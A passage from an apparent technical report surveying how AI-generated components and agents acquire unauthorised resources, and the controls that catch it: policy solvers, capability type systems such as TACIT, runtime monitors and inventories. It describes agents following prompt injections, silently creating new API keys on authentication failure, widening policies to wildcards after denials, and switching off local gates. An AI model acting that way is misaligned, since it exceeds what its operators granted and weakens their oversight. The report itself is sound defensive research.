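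The gap probably exists because most of these tools look for leaks and attacks. In a leak, the component reads a secret that already exists and sends it out, so the vocabularies have detailed entries for reading and sending. When a component acquires a key, the secret comes in from outside, often in the reply to an ordinary request.

A team can fill the gap for the services it uses by listing the library functions, commands and web addresses that raise limits or create keys, accounts or machines, and requiring approval for any component that can reach one of them. The list would be fairly short for one provider, but someone has to update it when the provider adds a service. Reviewers could still use general labels such as "network" to find where a component might acquire resources in ways the list doesn't cover.

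### Deployment files and cloud policies

The build-log component's deployment file allows 20 machines, but no function in the code starts one. The cloud service reads the file and starts the machines, so even a perfect call graph would not include them. The reviewer has to analyse the file directly. This is easier than analysing code in one respect, because in formats such as Terraform each resource to be created has a declared type, with separate types for machines, roles and access keys. A simple rule can therefore list the acquisitions in a file and compare them with the grant, which in this case includes no machines.

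Cloud policies are harder to check by eye. A policy is a set of rules about who may perform which actions on which objects. The rules can include wildcards, conditions and prohibitions, and a prohibition overrides any permission. Two policies that look different can allow the same things, and deleting a prohibition can widen access.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a check for this in its IAM Access Analyzer. It takes an old policy and a new one, and it passes only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. The underlying method comes from a system called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano, Cook and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula about a request r, which specifies who is asking, for what action, on which object and under what conditions:

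P(r) = (some permission in P matches r) and not (some prohibition in P matches r)

The new policy grants new access if there is a request r for which New(r) is true and Old(r) is false. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, searches for such a request. If it proves that none exists, the new policy allows no request that the old one denied. The proof covers all possible requests, which testing sample requests cannot do because there are infinitely many possible names and paths.

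Suppose the build-log component's old policy lets it read everything under build-logs/ except what is under build-logs/private/. The solver would handle three possible changes as follows:

| Change to the policy | New access? | A request that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit only build-logs/2026/ | No | None exists |
| Permit every path that starts with "build-" | Yes | Read build-secrets/key |
| Remove the prohibition on build-logs/private/ | Yes | Read build-logs/private/notes |

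The comparison is more exact than a call graph, because the solver finds only requests that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. It still over-approximates what the component will do, since the component may never make those requests.

Comparing a new policy with the old one also can't show that the old one was too permissive. If the old policy already let the component create access keys, an unchanged policy passes every time. A new component has no old policy, so the team would have to write a reference policy from the component's grant and compare against that. AWS has another check that suits this problem better. It tests whether a policy allows any action on a given list. A team could list creating access keys and starting machines, then run the check on every policy that a coding agent writes.

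Both checks deal with a component's permissions, but its authority can be wider than those. For example, a component's policy may let it take on a cloud role whose rights are set in a different policy. If someone later gives the role the right to create keys, the component gains that right even though its own policy hasn't changed. The team therefore has to check the policies of every role the component can take on, and check them again whenever one changes.

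## Can a programming language rule out acquisition that was not granted?

In Python, Go and most other widely used languages, any code can open a network connection or start another program by calling a library function. The operating system then checks the rights of the user account the program runs under, which are usually much wider than the task requires. Security researchers call this ambient authority. With ambient authority, the declaration of a function like cleanLog doesn't show that it runs a shell command, so capability inference has to search the whole call graph.

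Language designers can instead require code to receive a right before using it. In such a language, the build-log component would not compile if it contained a call that creates a key but had not been given the right to create keys.

### Effects in types and rights as objects

An ordinary type describes only a function's inputs and outputs. The function cleanLog takes text and returns text, and its type is the same whether or not it also starts a process. An effect system adds the possible effects to the type. John Lucassen and David Gifford described one in *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988). If the type of cleanLog allows only file reading, the compiler rejects a version that starts a process, even if it does so through another function.

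Object capabilities control the effects code can have by controlling which objects it holds. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966 as unforgeable tokens that give access to a resource. In the object-capability model, which Miller's thesis develops, each token is an ordinary object inside the program. Code can write to a file only if it holds the object for that file; knowing the file's name is not enough. It must get the object from code that already holds it, as when the shell passes two opened files to cat in Miller and Shapiro's example.

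Traditional object-capability languages such as E enforce access rights while the program runs, so a function's type doesn't show which objects it holds. A simple effect system shows that a function writes files, but not which ones. If types list the capability objects themselves, a reviewer can see from one line that a function writes files and which files it writes.

### How TACIT checks an agent's code

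*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a system called TACIT. The agent writes short programs in the language Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time. A server compiles each program with an additional check called capture checking and runs only those that pass. If a program fails, the model receives the compiler's error message and can try again. The programs can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

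Capture checking adds to a type a capture set, which lists the capability objects that a value of that type may use. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file f has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where Unit means it returns nothing useful. A function with an empty capture set is pure, so it can't write files, send requests or print. Like a call graph, a capture set is an over-approximation. However, the compiler can check each function separately, because the types of the functions it calls already list the capabilities they may use.

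To get access to a resource, a program calls one of three request functions and puts the code that needs the access in a block.

| Function | What the program specifies | What code in the block can do |
|---|---|---|
| requestFileSystem | A folder | Read and change files in it |
| requestExecPermission | A set of commands | Run those commands |
| requestNetwork | A set of hosts | Send web requests to them |

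Access expires when the block ends. A program might try to keep it by returning a function that reads a file later. The type of that function would include the file-system object in its capture set, but the type of the block's result can't refer to an object that exists only inside the block, so the program doesn't compile. Expiry applies only to objects in the program, so if code in the block created a key at a provider, the key would still work afterwards.

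The compiler makes sure that file access happens inside a block, and the library checks at run time that each path lies in the specified folder.

Some ordinary Scala features would let code get around capture checking. An unchecked cast can give a value a type that omits a capability it holds, and reflection lets code look up functions by name while it runs. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in safe mode, which forbids both. Safe mode also forbids libraries that nobody has declared safe, and annotations that switch off warnings. Library authors declare their code safe with the annotation @assumeSafe. Scala's reference page on safe mode gives the example of an email library that asks the user to confirm each message before sending it. Agents can't declare their own code safe, because safe mode rejects the annotation, according to VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction*.

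### The key-creation call

Suppose the build-log team provides two capability objects, `model` for requesting summaries and `keys` for creating API keys. The team declares that the component's summarising function may use only `model`, and the coding agent writes the rest:

```scala
val summarise: String ->{model} String = log =>
  try model.complete(log)
  catch case e: AuthenticationError =>
    val newKey = keys.create()
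    model.completeWith(newKey, log)
```

The compiler infers the capture set {model, keys} because the function uses both objects. The declared type allows only {model}, so the compiler rejects the function.

The type, like other declarations, has to come from the team's grant, because the function would also compile if the coding agent had written the type as `{model, keys}`.

The team also has to withhold more general rights. In TACIT's published interface, code at the top level of a session automatically has a right called IOCapability. With that right alone, it can call requestNetwork and specify the hosts itself. Code that creates keys could therefore compile at the top level. It fails to compile only if its type or its place in the program withholds the necessary right.

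Even a fixed set of hosts may be too coarse, as with AgentBound, if the provider creates keys at the same host that answers model calls. The example works because `model` and `keys` are separate wrapper objects, and somebody has to write such wrappers for every service. Odersky and colleagues report that the reusable part of their system is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and that the wrappers for each of two simulated customer-service systems took a few hundred more. They suggest that agents could help write wrappers, with people reviewing them before use.

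### What the experiments measured

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a sample software project that contained a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. With type protection on, the secrets came in a wrapper called Classified. A program could process the contents only with a pure function, and the result stayed in the wrapper. With protection off, the secrets were ordinary text.

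Two models each went through 131 trials with protection and 131 without. In 120 of each 131, an ordinary task came with a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the agent reads. In the other 11, the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them.

| Model | No leak, protection on | No leak, protection off | Leaks with injections, protection off | Leaks on direct requests, protection off |
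|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 0 of 120 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 3 of 120 | 8 of 11 |

Without protection, the models still refused or ignored most of the attacks, and 10 of the 13 leaks came from the small group of direct requests. The best argument for the type system is therefore how it prevents leaks, more than the size of the difference it made. A program that passes a wrapped secret to a function that prints it doesn't compile, whichever model wrote it.

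These tests measured leaks of secrets, and no trial measured whether an agent could acquire resources by creating a key, starting a machine or opening an account. The same check should work for those operations, since the compiler treats the right to create keys like any other right. However, the secrets were easy to identify because they were all in one folder. A provider's operations for acquiring resources may be spread over many services, and the experiment provides no evidence about how many of them a team would forget to wrap.

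Odersky and colleagues also tested whether writing typed programs made agents worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, all three models tested did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, and at most 8% of a model's programs needed another attempt after a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs, the one model they tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, or five fewer repairs. These results suggest that writing typed programs reduces task success only slightly, if at all, at least for work that fits the available wrappers.

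### Generated code that fills a hole

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group in Lausanne, describes a system in which the permissions of generated code depend on where it sits in a larger program. A programmer leaves a hole in the program and writes a request there, such as "summarise this log". When the program reaches the hole, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had typed it there.

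The generated code can use only the variables and functions visible from the hole, so this scope serves as its set of permissions. If `model` is visible and `keys` isn't, code that creates a key doesn't compile. In one of the paper's examples, a hole has access to an object for reading files. Code that reads a file and returns the text passes, but code that returns a function to read files later does not, because the function would carry the object out of its block.

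The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of generated code as a whole, which helps prevent acquisition. In a Python program, by contrast, a line that creates a key can run before a later error stops the program, so the key would exist even though the program failed.

A hole in an ordinary program may have far more in scope than it needs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the type system enforces a narrow scope, but the programmer has to arrange the code to create one. The generated code can also misuse any right it has.

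LACUNA's results are weaker than TACIT's. On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with the better of two models, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calling. That 14-point gap is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". With the weaker model, the figures were 29.1% and 33.2%, and on one group of tasks the compiler rejected 89% of that model's code. The two papers used different models and mostly different settings, so their results don't show whether typed code helps or hurts in general.

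Zhao and colleagues also ran LACUNA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. The attacker achieved their goal in 8 of 1,898 trials. TACIT had one such case on nearly the same set, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's choice. AgentDojo doesn't focus on acquisition either, though some of its simulated services can send money or share files.

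### Tools that an agent writes for itself

If a generated tool had rights that its author lacked, the author could use it to get around a grant. Amazon's L3M (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026) lets agents add tools but prevents this. Both the system and the new tools are written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs.

Every operation that touches files, the network or a cloud service requires a token, and only L3M's own code can make one. When an agent starts, L3M makes tokens only for the rights in the agent's grant. A tool that the agent writes must declare which kinds of effect it uses, and it can act only with tokens the agent already holds. Agents can't widen their own grants, and a sub-agent's initial grant can't exceed its parent's. Similarly, an agent lends part of its budget of model calls to its sub-agents and can't create more.

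Eisenach and colleagues prove many of these rules about the code that L3M actually runs. The proofs cover individual checks, not the whole system, and the proof about budgets covers only one round of lending. They have not proved that loading a malicious Lean file is harmless.

This control does not extend to what cloud credentials permit. L3M can sign a request to AWS on an agent's behalf, but AWS decides which cloud roles the credentials can take on. If those credentials allow their holder to create access keys, L3M's type for signing requests won't prevent it, so the team still has to choose suitable credentials.

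### Checking tool calls from outside

A team whose agents use Python or shell commands can keep a list of rights outside the model and check each tool call against it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that does this. CapScope borrows ideas from object capabilities, but the agent still names files and commands as text instead of holding objects for them.

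Before the agent reads any project files, CapScope gives a model the user's request and the list of file names. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on the agent's rights, so text that the agent reads later can't extend them. Each sub-agent then gets a smaller set of rights within that limit. For example, the right to edit source code might go to the sub-agent that repairs it but not to the one that runs tests.

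Bouras and colleagues compared four set-ups on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in five kinds of material, such as code comments and test output. They ran each set-up 75 times, always with the same model.

| Set-up | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
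| One set of rights for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

A list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the planted actions looked like normal project work. Most of the improvement came from giving each agent its own rights. A shared set of rights must cover the whole task, so it also lets the sub-agent that reads a planted instruction edit the code. The model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of the CapScope runs, and its repeated attempts after refusals account for some of the extra time. In two of the seven failed repairs, the predicted limit omitted a right the repair needed.

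The planted actions involved running a utility or writing a file, so this experiment didn't measure acquisition either. CapScope's rights cover reading, writing and running commands. If an agent may run a test program, the tests can do anything the surrounding sandbox allows. For the build-log component, CapScope would check the command that starts it but not the web request it uses to create a key. CapScope is therefore better suited to acquisitions that an agent attempts directly through its tools than to those attempted by code the agent has written.

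*AgentCap* (2026) describes another check of this kind, which uses tokens that limit how long a right lasts and how many calls it covers. The check also refuses any new right that would form a forbidden combination with rights the agent already holds. This could help when two permissions are harmless separately but together allow an acquisition.

### What lies outside the types

A compiler can type-check only the code it compiles. When a program in TACIT starts an external command, Scala's rules don't apply to what the command does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. If the build-log component is allowed to run a general shell or a cloud provider's command-line program, its type won't show whether it creates a key.

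Types can't cover what other programs do with a component's output, such as deploying code when a ticket carries a certain label. Capture sets describe the rights code holds inside the program, which may be less than its full authority.

The guarantee also depends on trusted libraries. Suppose the `model` wrapper creates a new key whenever authentication fails, and its author has declared it safe. The component could then cause an acquisition while using only `model`, and it would still compile. Reviewers have to read such wrappers carefully, but one review covers every component that uses the wrapper until somebody changes it.

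Odersky and colleagues leave side channels out of their guarantee. A program could reveal one bit of a secret by taking more or less time depending on the bit's value. This exclusion is a serious limitation for confidentiality, but probably less so for acquisition, because creating a key or starting a machine normally requires an explicit request.

Capture sets do not limit consumption either, so Zhao and colleagues use separate runtime limits on time, memory and the depth of nested model calls.

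The software is still new, and Scala's documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". Its underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues describe a proof for safe mode as further work.

The language is probably the biggest practical obstacle. Most agent frameworks build on Python, as Zhao and colleagues note, and the toolkit behind CapScope uses TypeScript. Neither language tracks capability objects in its types. Odersky and colleagues consider several alternatives to Scala, but all have drawbacks. Haskell can keep effects out of pure functions but has no built-in object capabilities, while a new language made for agents would lack the tools and examples of established languages.

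An agent written in Python can still use TACIT, because only the programs it submits have to be in Scala. TACIT protects the team only if the agent has no other way to act, such as an ordinary shell tool. It does not check existing Python components unless somebody rewrites them in Scala. A component that a coding agent writes from scratch is easier to cover, as long as the services it needs already have suitable wrappers.

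## Which acquisitions does static review miss, and what catches them at run time?

Static analysis can examine only the files that a reviewer has. A component may acquire resources through code that arrives after the review, or through another program that acts for it. The table lists five kinds of blind spot and the control that best covers each.

| Blind spot | Why static analysis fails | Control |
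|---|---|---|
| Behaviour chosen at run time | The command or function doesn't exist as a value until the program runs | Check each action just before it happens |
| Code fetched after review | The code is missing from the reviewed files | Refuse downloads, except of versions that someone has reviewed |
| External programs | The call graph ends where another program starts | Refuse new processes by default, and monitor the permitted ones |
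| Instructions in prose | The agent turns text into actions that appear in no code | Analyse text and code together, and check the agent's actions |
| A service with wider rights | The acquisition happens in another program, under that program's permissions | Have the service check what the requester is allowed to do |

All five are common in ordinary programs, which load plugins, call shell utilities and send requests to other services for good reasons. A blind spot leaves it unclear what the code acquires, but it isn't evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

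### What reviewers read and what agents run

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, measured how far an agent's commands depart from the text a scanner reads. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions of 39 skills in a sandbox and issued 144 commands. Only 2 appeared word for word in the skills' documentation. More importantly, 50 (35%) belonged to a class of operation absent from the corresponding skill's code blocks.

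The consequences were mild in this sample. All 50 commands were generic shell commands, and none belonged to a more serious class than those already in the documentation. Taneja and Weber work for the company that makes a gate for checking agents' commands, so they have an interest in showing that scanning isn't enough, but they published every command.

Taneja and Weber also examined 29,257 skills that three scanners and a language-model judge had all rated clean. Of these, 705 instructed the agent to do something that many organisations forbid, which in 658 cases was downloading and running code. One company published 506 of the 705, all with the same installation line. One person checked 100 skills by hand, reading their documented commands, and found that 92 did contain the forbidden instruction. None of the 92 showed any sign of malice, and most were normal software installers. Taneja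 and Weber acknowledge that this kind of check is a poor way to find a competent attacker.

Static analysis can recover some of the acquisitions it misses in prose instructions. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate a skill's instructions into short program statements, such as "read this file" or "send this data". They then combine these statements with the skill's bundled code in one graph and trace data through both. In one example, a skill's instructions require a backup of every edited presentation, and its backup script sends the file to an outside server. A reviewer needs both parts to see that presentations are being sent out, because the instructions describe a routine backup and the script doesn't show which files it will receive.

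In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the method caught 95% of the malicious ones on average across five models, and 80% of its alarms were correct. Its alarms were less reliable on a public registry, where malicious skills are rarer. It flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills there, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after running the candidates and reviewing the evidence by hand. They note that the method can miss resources whose names are computed only at run time. Its list of operations, like those of most of the static tools, also has no separate entry for creating a credential.

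Other scanners miss more; in *AgentTrap* (2026), the best outside scanner flagged 50 of 91 tasks that involved a malicious skill. These tests measure how well scanners recognise attacks. An unneeded key in a non-malicious component may be harder to spot because nothing about it looks like an attack.

### The confused deputy

A component can also cause an acquisition that it has no permission to perform itself. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the file.

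Checking the code would not have helped, because the part that produced debugging output was correct when it was written. According to Hardy, it became wrong when the compiler was given permission to write in its own folder. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler an object that both identifies the output file and gives the right to write to it. The opened files that the shell passes to cat work the same way.

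*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when the agent has permission to do so and the user doesn't. A generated component can take the user's place in this definition, with some other service in the agent's. Suppose a program at the build-log team's company creates an API key whenever it sees a certain kind of ticket, and posts the key in reply. A component that can post such a ticket and read the reply can get a key, although its own code never calls the function that creates one.

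Agents make this problem harder to control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, authority passes through a chain of people, sub-agents and services, and the harmful request can arrive inside a document or an email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that models tend to trust what other agents send them.

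The remedy is to check each request at run time, including the values it contains. Mellafe Zuvic (*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call. By default, none of them checks whether the values in a call are allowed, so an agent that may issue refunds can also choose the amount and the recipient.

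Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, compares these values with a policy that the operator wrote and refuses anything the policy doesn't cover. It allowed none of 48 prepared attacks and none of 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could see why earlier attempts had failed. The 0 of 48 result is for a version repaired after the prepared attacks revealed a flaw. A team could use the same kind of policy to limit the type and number of machines that a service starts for a component.

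### GoLeash: a policy for each package

Ordinary sandboxes apply one set of rules to a whole program. If one package in a Go program needs the network, every other package can use it too. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes a monitor that gives each package its own policy.

A program must ask the operating system's kernel whenever it wants to open a file, make a connection or start a process. Such a request is a system call. GoLeash handles each one as follows:

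1. It records the system call and the stack trace, which is the chain of functions that led to it.
2. It goes back through the chain, skipping Go's standard library, until it reaches a function from the application or a third-party package. It attributes the call to that package.
3. It translates the call into a capability, such as sending data or starting a process.
4. In analysis mode, it adds the package, the capability and the chain of packages to the policy. In enforcement mode, it compares them with the policy and can log a violation or end the process.

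Recording the whole chain protects against confused deputies inside the program. If a package that parses command-line options starts sending data through a networking package, the policy won't contain that chain, even though the networking package is allowed to send data.

Cesarano and colleagues tested GoLeash on five large Go projects, including Kubernetes. They inserted five kinds of malicious behaviour, one at a time, into every package that ran, which produced 3,265 altered programs. On average across the five projects, GoLeash identified 98% of the injected packages, compared with 32% for a single policy covering the whole program. Pooling all the altered programs gives about 99% and 36%. The single policy missed injected code whenever that code used only capabilities that another part of the program already needed.

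In a separate speed test, GoLeash increased processor time per request by 1.3% to 5.1%. It raised no false alarms, but Cesarano and colleagues checked for them using the same workload from which they had learned each policy.

### Where GoLeash and static analysis differ

Cesarano and colleagues also compared GoLeash with Capslock, which infers capabilities from the call graph. They counted an injection as detected if it needed a capability that the tool had not already attributed to the package. For injected code that sends system data to an outside server, GoLeash's detection rate was on average 65 percentage points higher. This comparison covers only packages that actually ran. Adding up the paper's counts for all five projects gives a fuller picture:

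| Packages | Number | Detected by GoLeash | Detected by Capslock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran, and in Capslock's analysis | 288 | 284 | 176 |
| Ran, but missing from Capslock's analysis | 365 | 364 | 0 |
| Never ran | 1,056 | 0 | 725 |

Capslock detected more injections overall, 901 against 648, because most packages never ran. Code that doesn't run does no harm, but a rare error may cause it to run later, so it makes sense to use static analysis to find what a component might do and a monitor to observe what it does. Among the packages that ran, Capslock was at a disadvantage partly because its labels are coarser. For example, it has one capability for both reading and writing files.

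A learned policy also depends on what happened during training. GoLeash will treat a legitimate operation as a violation if it didn't occur then. It will also permit any unwanted operations that did occur, such as the build-log component's nightly shell command, unless a person removes them from the policy.

GoLeash would probably miss the new API key, because its capabilities don't distinguish creating a key from calling the model. The stored chains don't help if both operations are in one package, because they list packages, not functions. Even if GoLeash detected the key's creation, it processes events asynchronously, so the request might go out before the process ends.

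GoLeash's list of capabilities includes changing resource limits, which none of the static tools' standard lists include. But GoLeash doesn't examine the details of a system call, so it can't distinguish a process raising its soft limit from one raising its hard limit.

### Tools that can reach other people's secrets

A component can also acquire a credential by reading one already on the machine. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, studied this risk in MCP servers that run on a user's computer. Such a server usually has all the user's file permissions, even if its tools are meant for a single folder. Approving a tool call in the agent's interface doesn't narrow those permissions.

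Huang and colleagues call the problem filesystem capability laundering. A tool launders capability if an attacker who influences its inputs could cause a file operation that the tool's description and deployment don't justify. For example, one tool for adding files to a code repository also accepted files from elsewhere on the computer, and a later call could display their contents. This resembles Hardy's compiler, because the caller chooses the file and the server opens it with its own permissions.

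The study began with 21,097 servers from nine registries. Many were hosted remotely, had no available code or wouldn't start, which left 4,806 for classification. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files even though their category didn't suggest it. This mismatch is only a screening signal, because many servers have good reasons to save data. Static analysis, which also relied on a language model, flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers.

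To confirm a candidate, the researchers placed a fake credential outside the folders that the tool should need. They then ran three tests:

- With no sandbox, a malicious input had to make the tool return the credential.
- Inside a sandbox limited to the expected folders, a normal input had to work.
- Inside the same sandbox, the malicious input had to fail.

The team confirmed 150 cases this way, 14 of them from other evidence such as a changed file. Each case pairs a tool with a sandbox policy and comes from a selected group of candidates, so the count can't be used to estimate what share of all servers is affected. The sandbox worked in every confirmed case because a case counted only if it did. The team reported 13 findings to maintainers, including two in Anthropic's Git server that have since been fixed.

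A language model drafted the sandbox policies, and nobody measured how accurately they reflect what each tool should be allowed to do. The main test looks for secrets in the tool's reply, so it can miss a tool that writes where it shouldn't. Huang and colleagues found one server that wrote a file outside its storage folder, and they note that detecting such cases requires comparing the files before and after the call.

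### Refusing acquisitions by default

A team that mainly wants to prevent resource acquisition can refuse the operations that lead to it and allow exceptions when a task needs them. In a test of Taneja and Weber's gate, an agent tried a high-risk action with 23 of 53 skills, and the gate blocked or held all 23. But the gate checks one command at a time, so it can miss an effect that depends on several commands. It also runs on the agent's own machine, where an agent with shell access could switch it off. Refusals are more reliable if the operating system or the cloud provider enforces them.

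Blocking new processes would stop the build-log component from running its shell command or using a cloud provider's command-line program. It wouldn't stop the component from creating a key, because the component sends that web request itself, without starting a new process.

Blocking outbound connections except to listed addresses prevents the component from fetching new code or opening an account with an unknown company. As with AgentBound, this may not stop the component from getting a new key from its own model provider. A listed service may also act as a confused deputy.

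Blocking cloud provisioning means giving the component a cloud role that can't create machines, keys or other roles. The provider enforces this restriction no matter which program sends the request, so it also covers fetched code and shell commands. It doesn't cover accounts with other providers, or machines that a deployment service starts under its own role.

### Finding what a run left behind

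Audit logs can reveal an acquisition that got past these refusals. Many cloud services can record each new key or machine, when it was requested and by which identity, so the team also knows what to revoke. But the team learns of the acquisition only after it has happened, and only in accounts it can see. If several components share a credential, the log may not show which one used it. If a confused deputy created the key, the log may list only the deputy.

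Monitoring on the component's own machine can help an analyst connect actions to what the model was asked to do. *AgentSight* (2025) does this by observing an agent's network traffic and system calls together. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentLoupe* that this connection fails when an action happens later or in an unrelated process, as it might with a scheduled job. Their system labels processes, files and connections with the model call they resulted from, at an average overhead below 8%. These labels are in the machine's kernel, so they probably can't follow a request into a cloud service.

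An inventory takes a different approach. The team lists all keys, accounts, machines, scheduled jobs and running processes before a run, lists them again afterwards, and looks for additions. This works for any of the five blind spots, because it doesn't matter how the component made the acquisition. However, an inventory misses:

- anything the component created and removed during the run
- a copy of an existing credential, which adds no new entry
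- anything in an account or service that nobody thought to list
- anything that appears after the second list

The timing of the second list matters because a run may not be over when its main program stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor, and *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a worker that still has a valid access token after the user has cancelled the task. A list made later would include the sub-agents, but it would include the token only if the issuing service can list active tokens. Other people's work will also show up as additions, so someone has to check the additions against the audit log.

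All of these runtime methods work only if the acquisition happens. The build-log component creates a key only when authentication fails, so an inventory after a normal night would show no new key. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) addresses this by designing test tasks around the risks of each skill. On 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, it classified 90% correctly, compared with 77% for the best static scanner, and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones, compared with 12%. The build-log team could do something similar by giving the component an expired key in a test account and checking whether it creates a new one.

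## Why do the credentials of generated components reach further than the task needs?

The build-log component can create a new API key only because one of its credentials permits it, although the team never granted that right. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because most quick ways of getting a component to work also give it more access than it needs.

### How the excess builds up

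A new component can't do much without credentials, and the developer's own are usually available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that connects to GitHub with its user's personal access token. With the broad "repo" scope, this token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, all usable on every repository the user has. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools, so 95% of the tools are excess. If the user has 25 repositories, the token covers 1,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

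Skills can gain access to credentials that nobody explicitly gave them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that many frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer. A bundled script can then read the same environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) and credential files as the user's other programs.

Broad defaults also give components more access than they need. A cloud policy can list each permitted action or use a wildcard, a symbol that stands for many actions. A single wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage service permits 106 actions. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the policies of 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs hosted functions, with what their code does. On average, the applications had 419 permissions and needed fewer than two.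 A minority of applications accounted for the excess, and slightly more than half had none. However, 18.8% held unneeded permissions that would allow privilege escalation. The applications studied were not specifically AI-written.

Policies also grow after access-denied errors. A coding agent can respond by adding the one missing permission or by switching to a wildcard. The wildcard is more likely to end the errors, and a test that only checks whether the component works will still pass. As with AgentBound's manifests, nobody notices a permission that is merely unnecessary, so policies tend to get wider over time.

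The evidence that agents behave this way comes from a similar but not identical behavior, their choice of tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which 6 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that such choices become more common after failures, and that instructing agents to follow least privilege (using only the rights a task needs) helps only slightly after those failures. Combining the instruction with labels that show each tool's privilege level is consistently more effective, but the paper presents the labels as a supplement to outside enforcement, not a replacement. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to tolerate temporary failures and use higher-privilege tools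 only as a last resort.

Asking a person to approve each extension may not help much either. One vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, although many of those requests may have deserved approval.

A credential can also last much longer than the task. If the build-log component runs for 20 minutes a night, a key that is valid for a year is in use for about 122 of its 8,760 hours. For the other 98.6% of the time, the component doesn't need the key, but anyone who steals it could still use it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but its explanation for why the keys still work is plausible. Copies of a key end up in build systems, container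 images and several repositories, and a team that revokes the key may break all of them.

The component's sub-agents only need to request summaries, but they may end up with all of the component's credentials. When one process starts another, the new process normally receives a copy of the first one's environment variables. If the credentials are stored there, starting eight sub-agents raises the number of processes holding them from one to nine, even though no line of code explicitly passes them on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore treats delegation as a separate level at which developers have to apply least privilege.

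### Counting the unused permissions

Suppose the coding agent gave the build-log component the developer's issue-tracker token, an administrator's key for the model provider and a cloud role with broad default permissions. The team then records which permissions the component uses over 30 nights, and authentication never fails during that time.

| Service | Permissions the credentials carry | Permissions used |
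|---|---|---|
| Log storage | List, read, write and delete logs | List and read logs |
| Issue tracker | Read, create, edit and delete tickets | Create tickets |
| Model provider | Request summaries, view usage, create keys, delete keys | Request summaries |
| Cloud account | Start machines, stop machines, create roles, create access keys | None |

If P is the set of permissions the credentials carry and U the set the component used, the unused share is

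1 − |U| / |P| = 1 − 4/16 = 75%

In practice, the share of permissions that go unused can be much higher. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions.

The unused share counts every permission equally, so it is easy to misread. Four of the 12 unused permissions would let the component acquire something: creating API keys, creating access keys, creating roles and starting machines. Removing the other eight would lower the unused share to 50%, but the component could still do all four of these things.

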